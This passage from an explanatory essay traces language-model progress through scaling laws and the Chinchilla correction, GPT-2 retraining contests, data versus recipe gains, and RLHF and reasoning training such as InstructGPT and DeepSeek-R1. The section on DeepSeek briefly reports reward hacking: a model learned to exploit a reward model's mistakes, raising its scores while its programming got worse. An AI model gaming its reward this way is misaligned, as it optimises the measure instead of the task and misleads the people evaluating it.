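Kaplan and colleagues also asked how to divide a fixed amount of compute between a larger model and more text. Because larger models learn more from each token, they concluded that most of any increase in compute should go into model size, writing that "big models may be more important than big data." They estimated that model size *N* should grow with compute *C* as *C*^0.73, and the number of tokens as *C*^0.27. With ten times the compute, the model should be about 5.5 times larger and train on only 1.8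 times as much text.

The formulas in "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" conflict at about 9 × 10²³ operations. If the training text grew as slowly with compute as the paper recommended, the predicted loss would fall below what its data formula allowed beyond that point. The paper described that point as many orders of magnitude away, but within months GPT-3 used a third of that compute.

### The Chinchilla correction

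DeepMind's Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, repeated the analysis with over 400 models. In one of three methods, they fixed nine compute budgets and, for each, trained models of many sizes, with every model using the full budget. The loss had a clear minimum at an intermediate size, because smaller models had too few parameters and larger ones were trained on too little text. As the budget grew, the best model size and the best number of tokens both grew roughly as the square root of compute. This works out to about 20 tokens per parameter, compared with 1.7 for GPT-3.

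They tested the rule with a model called Chinchilla, trained with the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla answered 67.6 percent correctly, compared with 60.0 percent for Gopher.

A formula for the loss makes the imbalance visible. It adds a penalty for having too few parameters and a penalty for having too little text to the loss that no model can remove. Hoffmann and colleagues' published constants for it were unreliable, as Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues showed in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024). Refitting part of the data, they got

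$$L(N,D)=1.82+\frac{482}{N^{0.348}}+\frac{2085}{D^{0.366}}$$

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Size penalty | Data penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.05 | 0.13 | 2.00 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.08 | 0.08 | 1.97 |

Gopher had more parameters than it could use with so little text.

The 2020 analysis went wrong for technical reasons. Training steps normally shrink gradually toward the end of a run. Kaplan and colleagues planned every run for the same length and treated the loss partway through as the result of a shorter run. But the steps were still large at that point, so a run planned to end there would have reached a lower loss. Hoffmann and colleagues also point out that many of the 2020 models were very small. Gundlach and colleagues cite later research that also attributes the error to the small model sizes, as well as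 to leaving the word vectors out of the parameter count and using the same warm-up period in every run.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* estimates that the correction cut the compute needed for a given loss by a factor of 2 to 4 at the scale of the leading models. Gundlach and colleagues get 3.7 at 2023 budgets, assuming that developers had followed the 2020 recipe, which is unclear for many models. The waste grows with scale, so GPT-3 probably wasted less. A better-proportioned model could have matched it with about 1.6 times less compute according to the refitted constants, or about 3 times less according to Hoffmann and colleagues' original ones. Since companies were roughly quadrupling their training compute each year, a factor of 2 to 4 equals six months to a year of growth in compute.

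Getting the split between model size and training data right in 2020 would also have required more text. GPT-3's compute would have suited a model of about 50 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens, twice as many as OpenAI had collected. A smaller model also takes less compute to run after training, as Hoffmann and colleagues point out, and developers have since gone far past 20 tokens per parameter, with Qwen3-8B trained on 4,500 per parameter.

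### The people who wanted to scale

Andrew Ng, who started the Google Brain research group, describes earlier attitudes to scaling in *Focus on the Future, Learn From the Past*. He recalls that around 2008, Yoshua Bengio advised him to work on inventing algorithms rather than bet on scaling. But by 2010, two members of Ng's Stanford group, Adam Coates and Honglak Lee, had made a chart that convinced him to scale. It compared several kinds of models, all of which did better as they got larger. Ng says this chart was the main reason he pushed to start Google Brain and made scaling its first goal.

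Ng was right in the end, but his example shows that enthusiasm for scale was not enough. In 2012 Google Brain used 16,000 processor cores to train a network on unlabeled images from YouTube. The network developed a unit that responded to cats, which made headlines, but few people used this expensive method for long. AlexNet, trained the same year on labeled photographs with two gaming cards, had far more influence on the field.

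Ilya Sutskever, who helped build AlexNet and later cofounded OpenAI, was at least as confident. He ended a 2014 talk on translation by saying that a very big network trained on a big dataset was guaranteed to succeed. But in 2025 he said the "age of scaling" had begun only in 2020.

Google had less reason than most to wait. Jakob Uszkoreit, who had proposed building the transformer, told Steven Levy of *Wired* in 2024 that Google could probably have had GPT-3 or even GPT-3.5 in 2019 or 2020. He thought people there had seen what was possible, and that the harder question was why they did nothing with it. On his dates, GPT-3 would have arrived at most a year earlier, and GPT-3.5, which came out in 2022, two or three years earlier, though GPT-3.5 also needed training with human feedback. Uszkoreit was speaking with hindsight, but Google had a capable chatbot, Meena, by January 2020 and chose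 not to release it.

### Were larger runs affordable before 2018?

An obvious objection is that researchers who believed in scaling earlier still could not have afforded the chips. In 2017, Hestness and colleagues kept running out of memory, and their longest runs took six weeks, even though their networks were far smaller than GPT-3. The table gives estimates of how many graphics cards of the kind used to train AlexNet each GPT model would have needed for a five-week run in 2012. The prices are based on Epoch AI's estimate of about 300 dollars a card and exclude everything else, including electricity and the rest of the computers.

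| Model | Operations | Cards | Price of the cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 8 × 10¹⁹ | 50 | $16,000 |
| GPT-2 | about 10²¹ | 700 | $200,000 |
| GPT-3 | 3 × 10²³ | 200,000 | $65 million |

These numbers are optimistic, because thousands of cards would not work together as efficiently as two. GPT-3's weights alone would have filled the memory of more than 100 cards. The reply is therefore correct for GPT-3, which could not have been built in 2012 however strongly people believed in scaling. It is much weaker for GPT-1, whose compute a well-funded university group could have bought. Without the transformer, the group would have trained an LSTM, which would have achieved less with the same compute, but ULMFiT and ELMo show that it would still have been useful.

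Lack of data probably wasn't what kept large companies from pretraining on text earlier. In 2007 Thorsten Brants and colleagues at Google built tables of word sequences for translation from two trillion tokens of web text, more than six times as many as GPT-3 trained on. University researchers had less data, and a standard public collection of a billion words appeared only in 2013.

Large neural language models also existed before GPT-2. In 2016 a Google team that included Rafal Jozefowicz and Noam Shazeer trained an LSTM with about a billion parameters on a public collection of text, using 32 graphics chips for three weeks. They wanted to lower the record perplexity on that collection, and they cut it from 51 to 30. They did not test whether the model could summarize an article or answer questions. It might not have done either well, since the collection consisted of single sentences in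 random order.

Besides lacking money, researchers didn't know what a lower loss would be good for. The learning curves predicted only the loss. By Baidu's exponent, halving the loss of a next-word predictor would take about 39,000 times as much data. A manager who read that in 2017 could reasonably have concluded that language modeling was a bad investment. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues still listed as an open question whether a lower loss would improve performance on useful tasks. The sentiment unit and GPT-2's summaries were the first real hints that it would, and they came from people who had already decided to train larger models and see what happened.

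Within two years of GPT-3, AI21 Labs, DeepMind, Google, and Microsoft with Nvidia had all built models of 137 to 530 billion parameters, which suggests that money and hardware were not the main obstacle to scaling by 2020. Like GPT-3, most of these models were trained on about 300 billion tokens, which was too few for their size.

If researchers had committed to pretraining earlier, it could plausibly have become a standard tool by 2014 or 2015, three or four years before it did. A model like GPT-3 could have come only perhaps one to two years earlier, because the transformer and the chips that OpenAI used both came out around mid-2017. Other companies were also scaling up, but more slowly. Nvidia trained a model with 8.3 billion parameters in 2019, Google one with 11 billion, and Microsoft one with 17 billion in early 2020. If OpenAI had not built GPT-3, somebody would have reached its size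 in late 2021 or 2022 at that pace, although all three companies had already seen GPT-2.

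## GPT-2 retrained with later methods and later data

Karpathy's work on the 1989 digit reader showed what later knowledge could have done for a very small network. GPT-2 allows a better test for language models because it is large enough to resemble the models that followed, and retraining it is now cheap enough that people do it in public contests. The contests hold different things fixed, so comparing them gives a rough idea of how much of the improvement came from chips, from training recipes and from better text.

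### From $43,000 to $73

OpenAI trained the largest GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for a week. At 8 dollars per chip-hour, the rental price at the time, that comes to about $43,000. Karpathy (2026), in *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100*, reported matching it for $73 with nanochat, his own short training program. The run took 3.04 hours on eight Nvidia H100 chips, which together rent for about $24 an hour. The cost had fallen by a factor of about 600 in seven years, or a factor of about 2.5 each year.

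"Matching" here means reaching GPT-2's score on CORE, which combines 22 tests of knowledge and reasoning. GPT-2 scored 0.2565 and Karpathy's model scored 0.2585. The choice of tests matters because Karpathy's model was trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages selected for their educational value, while GPT-2 was trained on pages that Reddit users had linked to. A comparison based on continuing news stories or forum posts would probably have given a smaller factor. Neither price includes the experiments before the final run.

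Karpathy lists record times on the project's page, *nanochat* (Karpathy, 2025). By early February 2026, larger batches and 8-bit arithmetic had helped cut the record to 2.76 hours. In March, a switch from FineWeb-Edu to ClimbMix, a text collection from Nvidia, cut it to 2.02 hours, or about $48, the largest reduction since the first nanochat run. Ten days later the record was 1.65 hours, according to RepoPilot, a site that summarizes software projects. The last changes are labeled "autoresearch", which suggests that a program found them. At the same rental price, that run cost about $40, less than a thousandth of the 2019 cost.

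### The GPT-2 speed contest

*Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, Bernstein and colleagues, 2024) sets the rules for an older contest, which uses the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters. Contestants try to bring the loss on FineWeb, a large collection of web text, down to 3.28 (a perplexity of about 27) as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. They may change the network and the program but not the stream of training tokens. Since the chips and the data are fixed, any gain must come from the recipe or from faster software.

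The contest started in May 2024 from a time of 45 minutes, set by Karpathy's own reproduction of GPT-2. In October 2026 Herman Brunborg got it down to 6.7 seconds, as he describes in *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026). The whole improvement is a factor of about 400. These changes saved the most:

| Change | Date | Before | After | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better step sizes, rotary position encoding | June 2024 | 45 min | 31.4 min | 1.4 |
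| Muon optimizer | October 2024 | 31.4 min | 24.9 min | 1.3 |
| Squared rectified units, normalized queries and keys, some weights starting at zero | October 2024 | 22.3 min | 15.2 min | 1.5 |
| More skip connections, limits on the outputs | November 2024 | 10.8 min | 8.2 min | 1.3 |
| FlexAttention, with much longer stretches of text | November 2024 | 7.2 min | 5.0 min | 1.4 |
| N-gram hints | October 2026 | 39.9 s | 6.7 s | 6.0 |

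Through most of 2025, a typical record cut the time by only 1 or 2 percent.

The last entry, Brunborg's program, looks up n-grams, which are short sequences of tokens, and gives the network hints from them. Bengio's group similarly combined their 2003 network with a table of n-grams, the kind of model that neural language models replaced. A small network with a few seconds to train has little time to memorize common phrases, so the lookup helps it a great deal. A large model learns those phrases anyway, so I expect the lookup would help it much less.

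Muon has already proved useful at large scale. For each grid of weights, the slopes form a grid of the same shape, and this grid usually pushes the weights much harder in some directions than in others. Muon evens this out. It scales the grid down and then repeats a calculation five times that changes the strength *s* of the push in each direction to

$$3.4445\,s-4.7750\,s^3+2.0315\,s^5$$

If one direction starts ten times as strong as another, say 0.995 and 0.0995, the two end up nearly equal, at about 0.70 and 0.71. The network then also learns from the weak directions, which Adam tends to neglect because it adjusts each weight separately. Jordan and colleagues found that Muon needed about a third less text for the same result and added less than 2 percent to the running time. Two large Chinese models, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, were later trained with Muon. The repeated calculation is a variant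 of a method that Günther Schulz published in 1933.

Most of the gains came from ideas already in print. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, classified the 77 records set up to March 2026 by the source of their ideas. By then, training time was down to 1.43 minutes. Ideas taken directly from papers or software libraries sped up training by a factor of 6.7, adapted ideas by another factor of 3.0, and new ideas by 1.6. The total speedup was 31, which matches the product of these factors apart from rounding.

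In a later note, METR (2026) estimated from interviews with two frequent contributors that each further 1 percent improvement takes about 16 hours of labor, worth roughly $2,500. At that rate, the 2.2-fold speedup from 188.5 seconds in January 2025 to 85.6 seconds in March 2026 took about 1,300 hours, worth some $200,000, or nearly five times the estimated price of OpenAI's 2019 run. A team given the finished recipe would have saved this labor as well as the compute.

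It is less clear how much of the speedup carries over to larger models. Jordan and colleagues scaled up their October 2024 version to 1.5 billion parameters and matched the full GPT-2 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible endings, for $233. Karpathy's earlier reproduction had cost $576, about 2.5 times as much. On the small model, the same version was about 3.5 times as fast as the starting point. A contributor's essay, *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, warns that not every trick will work at larger scales.

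### Seven recipes and seven collections of text

The speed contest leaves out changes in data, while nanochat's record changes the data along with everything else. In September 2026 two researchers published an experiment that varied training recipes and data separately. They chose one published recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained small models on all 49 combinations. The recipes range from GPT-2's to the one used for OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The text collections range from OpenWebText, an imitation of GPT-2's training text with about 9 billion tokens, to UltraFineWeb, whose makers trained a classifier to select the web pages that help a model most.

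They also trained models at five compute budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP, choosing the best split of compute between model size and amount of text for each combination. They compared the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice. They could not compare losses because a model gets a lower loss on text that resembles its training text.

At 10¹⁹ FLOP, switching from 2019 text to 2025 text gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0, and switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe gave 3.7. The two gains seemed mostly independent, so a better recipe helped about as much with old text as with new. In the grid of 49 models, adding a fixed number of points for each recipe and a fixed number for each text collection explained 88 percent of the variation in scores.

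The researchers also give yearly rates of 1.51 for data, 1.24 for recipes and 1.57 for changing both together. Over six years, changing both comes to a factor of about 15, which is not much more than the data alone and well below the 44 from multiplying the separate gains. So the gains overlap considerably when measured in compute, even though they nearly add up when measured in points. One possible reason is that very small models score close to chance on such tests, which makes large savings hard to measure. Each combination in the grid was also trained only once, so some of the variation is noise.

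Some individual results look strange. The Pile, a 2020 collection from 22 sources, did much worse than the older OpenWebText. Its medical papers, patents, court opinions and program code help little with easy questions in ordinary English. GPT-NeoX's recipe did better than GPT-2's at the smaller budgets but worse at the largest. Choosing different tests or representative recipes would have changed the factors.

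The researchers gave every model the same maximum text length and GPT-2's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, so the comparison does not measure progress in tokenizers or in handling long texts. The tokenizer matters a little. In January 2025 a contestant in the speed contest switched to a better one, against the rules, and beat the record by 7 percent. OLMo 2 may have had an advantage because its developers had published good step sizes for small models, while the researchers had to find step sizes for the other recipes through a limited search.

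Their most important reservation is that the experiment barely measures the benefit of methods that keep large runs from failing, which have been the focus of much of the work on recipes since 2019. As models grow, gradients can explode, memory can run out and thousands of chips can sit idle waiting for one another. A model trained with 10¹⁹ FLOP hardly has these problems. Compute-equivalent gain is also the wrong unit for such methods, as it is for the training of hidden layers.

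The gain from better data could also shrink in larger models. A small model can store relatively little, so the quality of its training text matters more than it does for a large model, which can absorb mediocre text without much harm. Strict filtering also leaves less text. Since developers now train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, they would have to repeat a small, clean collection dozens of times, and after enough repetitions a larger, less filtered collection works better.

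### Dividing up the 600-fold fall

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) splits nanochat's saving into four factors. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who says he has never trained a language model, presents the numbers as a plausible guess that he didn't check in detail. The shares below are calculated from logarithms because the factors multiply.

| Source of the saving | Factor | Share |
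|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 | 28% |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 | 25% |
| Optimizations for particular chips | 2.5 | 14% |
| Better data | 8 | 33% |
| Together | 600 | 100% |

The product 6 × 5 × 2.5 × 8 is exactly 600 because Byrnes chose the factors to fit, so the match is not evidence that they are right. Only the hardware factor has an outside source. Epoch AI estimates that the computation a dollar buys grows by 30 percent a year, which compounds to a factor of about 6.3 over seven years.

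Counting operations gives a rough check. Better algorithms and data reduce the number of operations, while better hardware and optimizations reduce the price of each one. Karpathy estimates that training nanochat took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and GPT-2 took about 10²¹, so the number of operations fell by a factor of about 25. The price per operation must then have fallen by a factor of about 24. Byrnes's numbers imply factors of 40 for the number of operations and 15 for the price. The two splits would agree if GPT-2 had taken 1.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is well within the uncertainty.

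Readers of the essay mostly objected to what it said about optimizations. One pointed out that large training runs reached 30 percent of their chips' top speed in 2019 and about 40 percent in 2024, a gain of much less than a factor of 2.5. Another noted that TPUs were already very efficient at the multiplications that make up most of GPT-2's computation. Byrnes originally gave optimizations more weight and revised the essay after such comments. Developers do a lot of optimization, but much of it only keeps utilization from falling as chips get faster and clusters get larger.

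His guesses of 5 for algorithms and 8 for data are fairly close to the 3.7 and 12.0 that the two researchers measured seven months later. The tests and budgets were different, so the agreement may be partly luck. Still, the figure for data is larger than the figure for algorithms in both cases.

### Is most algorithmic progress data progress?

Beren Millidge argued for this more broadly in "Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress", which Anson Ho, who led the statistical study of 230 language models, discusses in a 2026 essay for Epoch AI. Millidge points out that developers used to train on raw web pages and now train on heavily processed text, some of it written by other models and much of it aimed at the tasks they care about. They also spend heavily on this data. Surge AI, which sells training data, had more than a billion dollars in revenue. Microsoft's small Phi models, trained largely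 on textbook-like material written by larger models, did much better on tests than their size would suggest.

Ho adds a case with clearer numbers. DistilBERT is a smaller copy of the language model BERT, trained to imitate BERT's outputs, a method called distillation. It kept 97 percent of BERT's performance and took 3 percent of the compute to train, though that figure excludes the compute used to train BERT itself. Distillation takes much less compute to match a level that an existing model has already reached, which explains a lot about falling prices but less about how the best models improve.

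The strength of Millidge's argument depends partly on how progress is measured. Ho's 2024 study measured how well models predicted standard texts, and Byrnes points out that better training data helps only slightly with that. Millidge's argument therefore can't explain most of the progress in that study, though it may well explain most of the progress on exams and practical tasks. This difference in measures also explains why such different changes improve results in the speed contest and in nanochat.

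People also disagree about what counts as an algorithmic advance. One of Byrnes's readers would include text written by models, since better algorithms produced it. Another made the same point about FineWeb-Edu, which no human selected page by page. This is reasonable, but to judge what an earlier team could have done, it is more useful to ask what each improvement required than how to classify it.

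A more substantial disagreement concerns Gopher, DeepMind's 2021 model. It matched the HellaSwag scores of two families of open models from 2023, Pythia and Cerebras-GPT, with about a tenth of the compute. A reader took this as evidence of large algorithmic gains without distillation or synthetic data. Byrnes replied that DeepMind had 2.1 terabytes of text from books, about twenty times as much book text as in the Pile, the dataset on which both open families trained. The later experiment gives his reply some support, because the Pile did badly there too. DeepMind may also have had a better training recipe, and nobody outside the company can easily separate its effect from that of the data.

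Ho thinks that data and scale-dependent gains both matter but still don't fully explain the numbers. His best guess is that better software, including data and post-training, reduces the compute needed for a given capability about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50. He admits that this guess could easily change. At tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, and he finds it hard to believe that changes to the architecture could account for that.

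The GPT-2 results show much slower progress than Ho estimates. Excluding hardware improvements, the 600-fold fall becomes 100-fold over seven years, or slightly less than 2-fold a year. The results differ partly because Ho includes later training stages, and presumably also because some improvements only help models much larger than GPT-2. His interval barely includes the GPT-2 rate, so anyone who trusts the small experiments should not simply apply his central estimate to 2019.

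On this evidence, curating data improved small language models more than six years of changes to the recipe did. Data curation rarely appears on lists of great ideas, perhaps because there was no single discovery to put a date on. GPT-2's training data had already been curated in a simple way, using Reddit votes, so the factor of 12 measures only the gain from later curation.

### What a 2019 team could have used

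Most of the recipe required only knowledge. Rotary position encoding, squared rectified units, normalized queries and keys, and Muon all use ordinary arithmetic that a TPU v3 could do. The evidence suggests that together they were worth a factor of 2.5 to 5 at GPT-2's scale. The team could have used them without understanding why they worked, but without the finished list it would have faced the same slow search as the contestants.

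The sixfold fall in hardware prices required newer chips, and so did 8-bit arithmetic, which saved only a few percent. FlashAttention depended only partly on newer chips. It calculates attention in blocks that fit into a chip's small, fast memory, which avoids sending the full table of scores to the slower main memory. Programmers could have written something like it in 2019, but nanochat uses a version for the H100, and the original GPT-2 ran on TPUs that already did most of the calculation efficiently.

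Most of the later text collections are selections from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that already existed in 2019. The GPT-2 team lacked a good way to select from it. To build FineWeb-Edu, researchers had Llama 3, a model from 2024, grade nearly half a million pages for educational value, then trained a small classifier to imitate the grades. People could have done the grading instead. At a minute per page and ten dollars an hour, half a million pages would have cost about $80,000. That is twice the price of the GPT-2 run, but the work would have required only about one percent as many judgments as ImageNet had needed ten years earlier.

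The classifier would also have been feasible in 2019. BERT came out in 2018, and its smaller version has 110 million parameters. If the filter kept one page in ten, the classifier would have had to process 200 billion tokens to collect 20 billion good ones. At two operations per parameter per token, that takes about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than a twentieth of GPT-2's training compute. A year later, OpenAI filtered Common Crawl with a simpler classifier for GPT-3. So in 2019 the team mainly lacked a reason to believe that such careful selection would be worth more than the training run itself.

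A 2019 team that knew about model-written textbooks and distillation could not have used either. GPT-2 could not have written a reliable textbook, and distillation needs a better model to imitate. The only alternative was to pay people to write the text, and billions of tokens would have cost too much.

If human graders had worked about as well as Llama 3, the recipe and the filtered text together might have cut the compute needed to train GPT-2 by a factor of 15, based on the experiment with 49 combinations, or 40, based on Byrnes's estimate. Training GPT-2 on the chips of 2019 would then have cost between $1,100 and $2,900. More likely, OpenAI would have spent the same $43,000 on a better model, roughly equal to one trained the old way with 15 to 40 times the compute, or perhaps less if the gain from better data shrinks as models grow. Fifteen months after GPT-2, OpenAI trained GPT-3 with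 about 300 times as much compute as GPT-2.

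## Reinforcement learning on language models: human feedback and step-by-step reasoning

GPT-3 could continue almost any text, but that is different from doing what a user asks. Asked for five birthday party ideas, it might list them, or it might add four more requests, as if continuing a page of writing exercises. Reinforcement learning can correct this. The model produces output, a person or a program scores it, and training makes high-scoring output more likely. Nobody has to write the ideal answer, as long as there is some way to tell better answers from worse ones.

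In 2022 OpenAI based the scores on people's preferences, and in 2024 it used answers that a program can check. The basic algorithms for both methods existed before GPT-3 in 2020, so both could plausibly have come sooner.

### Learning from comparisons

A helpful answer is hard to define with a formula, but people can usually say which of two answers they prefer. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues used such comparisons to train simulated robots and programs that played Atari video games. OpenAI applied the method to summarizing text in 2019 and 2020. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues applied it to GPT-3 for a wide range of requests.

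They hired 40 contractors, who wrote good answers to some of about 13,000 prompts, and trained GPT-3 to imitate such answers. For another 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked several of the model's answers. A second network, the reward model, learned to predict these rankings. It gives every answer a score *r*, and the predicted probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is

$$P(A \text{ over } B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

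If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the probability is 73 percent. Finally, the language model answered 31,000 prompts that had no human labels, the reward model scored the answers, and an algorithm called PPO adjusted the language model's weights to raise the scores. PPO dates from 2017 and limits how much a single update can change the model.

The result was InstructGPT. The contractors preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. They preferred the full-size InstructGPT to GPT-3 85 percent of the time, and 71 percent of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples of following instructions. On tasks such as summarizing, where the answer should contain only information from the input, InstructGPT made things up 21 percent of the time and GPT-3 41 percent. InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests, but continuing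 to train it on ordinary text during reinforcement learning removed much of that decline.

The small model was better than the large one at giving people what they had asked for, which pretraining does not reward, though it had no more knowledge. Steven Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* therefore lists human feedback among the changes that are important but not really measurable as efficiency.

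A model with 1.3 billion parameters is slightly smaller than GPT-2, so size would not have prevented OpenAI from doing this in 2019. The small model had trained on far more text than GPT-2, but by the usual rule its training took about 2.3 × 10²¹ operations, which would have cost roughly $100,000 at the price of the GPT-2 run. Suitable prompts might have been harder to find. Even GPT-3's customers rarely submitted plain instructions, so the contractors had to write the first ones themselves.

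Such an assistant would have been quite limited. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) tested whether GPT-3 models could use written feedback to remove offensive words from a sentence. The largest model succeeded 38.5 percent of the time, compared with 8.7 percent for the 6.7-billion-parameter model and about 1 percent for the two smaller ones.

John Schulman, who led the development of PPO and cofounded OpenAI, is more optimistic. According to TeamDay's *John Schulman*, he thinks a few people with full hindsight could have reached GPT-3.5's level in 2018 or 2019. The cost doesn't rule this out. If later recipes and text had cut GPT-3's compute by a factor of 15 to 40, as they might have for GPT-2, a model of GPT-3's quality would have cost between $320,000 and $860,000 at 2019 prices. But the savings may be smaller for large models, and "full hindsight" has to include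 the work of selecting the text.

### From step-by-step prompts to o1

A language model does about the same amount of computation for every token. If someone has three boxes of 24 pencils and gives away 17, a model that must immediately answer how many remain has to do both calculations before it writes the first token of the answer. If it first writes that 3 × 24 = 72, it can read the 72 back through attention and only has to subtract. In 2022 researchers showed that large models solve many more problems with chain-of-thought prompting, in which the prompt contains worked examples or just the sentence "Let's think step by step".

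Prompting uses only the reasoning a model learned from its training text. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, which it had trained by reinforcement learning to write long chains of reasoning before answering. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong high school students, GPT-4o solved an average of 9.3 percent of the problems per attempt, while the full version of o1 solved 79.2 percent. OpenAI published few details of the training.

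### How DeepSeek trained R1

The Chinese company DeepSeek described its own method four months later, in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Training started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model that uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. In each training step, the model received 32 questions and wrote 16 solutions to each. A program checked final answers to math questions against the known answers and ran code against tests. A correct solution earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. The model also earned a reward for marking where its reasoning ended and its answer began, but no reward depended on the content of the reasoning.

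The algorithm, GRPO, then compares each solution's reward *r*ᵢ with the rewards of all 16 solutions to the same question:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Here std is the standard deviation. Training makes the tokens of a solution more likely if *A* is positive and less likely if it is negative. If one solution out of 16 is correct, its *A* is about 3.9 and each wrong one gets about −0.26, so a rare success has a large effect. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean, and the model learns nothing about how to solve the problem. GRPO dates only from 2024, but DeepSeek found that carefully tuned PPO did nearly as well in a mathematics test.

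DeepSeek trained the model for 10,400 steps, using 5.3 million solutions in total. The model's AIME score on a single attempt rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent, and taking the most common of 16 answers raised it to 86.7 percent. The solutions also grew much longer. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common, although DeepSeek had not shown the model any examples of checking its work at this stage.

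This first model, R1-Zero, was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For R1 itself, DeepSeek began with a few thousand readable examples and alternated between imitation and reinforcement learning. R1 scored 79.8 percent. Renting the chips to train both models would have cost $294,000, not counting pretraining and earlier experiments.

Checkable answers made such long training possible. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that they make a learned reward model optional. A language model can learn to exploit a reward model's mistakes. DeepSeek saw the scores from one keep rising while the language model got worse at programming, so it used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage.

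### How much reasoning training was worth

In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, published in August 2025, Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated the compute-equivalent gain from reasoning models. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores of OpenAI's GPT models at different amounts of pretraining compute, then used it to estimate how much compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, GPT-4o would have needed about 9 times as much compute as it used. Across three tests and several pairs of models from OpenAI and Anthropic, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central value of about 10. The reasoning models had probably taken less than 20 percent more compute to train.

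Part of this gain comes from longer answers. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet can run with or without extended thinking. Ho and Berg compared it with its predecessor and attributed roughly half of the gain to training and half to the extra thinking. If the total gain is a factor of 10, each contributes a factor of about 3. Extended thinking also made the answers 10 to 20 times as long, which shifts some of the cost from the developer to users.

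Ho and Berg had few data points and had to guess which models shared a base. They also ignored other improvements in pretraining, which could make their estimate too low. The choice of tests probably matters more. Mathematics and science questions with definite answers suit this kind of training, while OpenAI reportedly found little improvement in personal writing. About a tenth of the benchmarks that Epoch AI tracks showed essentially no gain.

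Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index. In its September 2026 data, the best models have gained 14 points a year since the first o1 models two years earlier, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. Reinforcement learning can't explain all of this difference, because Epoch AI counts every model after February 2025 as a reasoning model, and those models differ from earlier ones in many other ways.

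DeepSeek's models allow a closer comparison. V3 scored 133.1, and R1, built on the same base and released less than a month later, scored 139.7, a difference equal to about a year of progress at the old rate. The difference probably understates the effect, since DeepSeek had trained V3 partly on the output of an earlier reasoning model.

Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 and concentrated on post-training (everything after pretraining) a smaller model. GPT-5 still scored 12 points higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds that the compute needed to match a given level of performance fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year between 2023 and 2025, compared with about 3 in older data on pretraining alone. Distillation probably explains a good part of that. Nobody outside the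 companies can say how much reinforcement learning contributed because, as Epoch AI points out, there is too little public data on post-training compute.

### New abilities or old ones

A model that solves a problem in 2 percent of its attempts will usually fail it in an ordinary test, but with 128 attempts it has a 92 percent chance of solving it at least once. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities. They therefore gave models many attempts at each problem, before and after training, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right.

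The trained models solved more problems when allowed one attempt at each, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when allowed tens or hundreds. On one set of problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that training makes the model use successful lines of reasoning more often but stop using others that it occasionally needs. Distillation, by contrast, could teach a model reasoning that its base lacked.

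The base models might have just been guessing, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to some of the hardest problems. In a set of school word problems, the base model had reached the right answer to 25 of the hardest, and it had at least one valid solution for 24 of them. The trained model had valid solutions for 23 of 25. The base models also caught up on programming problems, where guessing hardly ever passes the tests.

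Wen, Liu and Zheng (2026) disagree with this interpretation. They argue that reinforcement learning promotes correct reasoning and reduces lucky guesses, so counting only final answers overstates the base model's reasoning ability. Both effects could be real. Yue and colleagues also used open models and fairly modest training runs, and they suggest that longer training could do more. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a suitable sequence of problems can take a model beyond what its base model can do.

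The dispute makes little difference to someone who needs one reliable answer, but it matters a great deal for judging what could have been done in 2020, because a method that mostly makes successes more frequent works only on a model that already succeeds sometimes.

### Trying it on GPT-3

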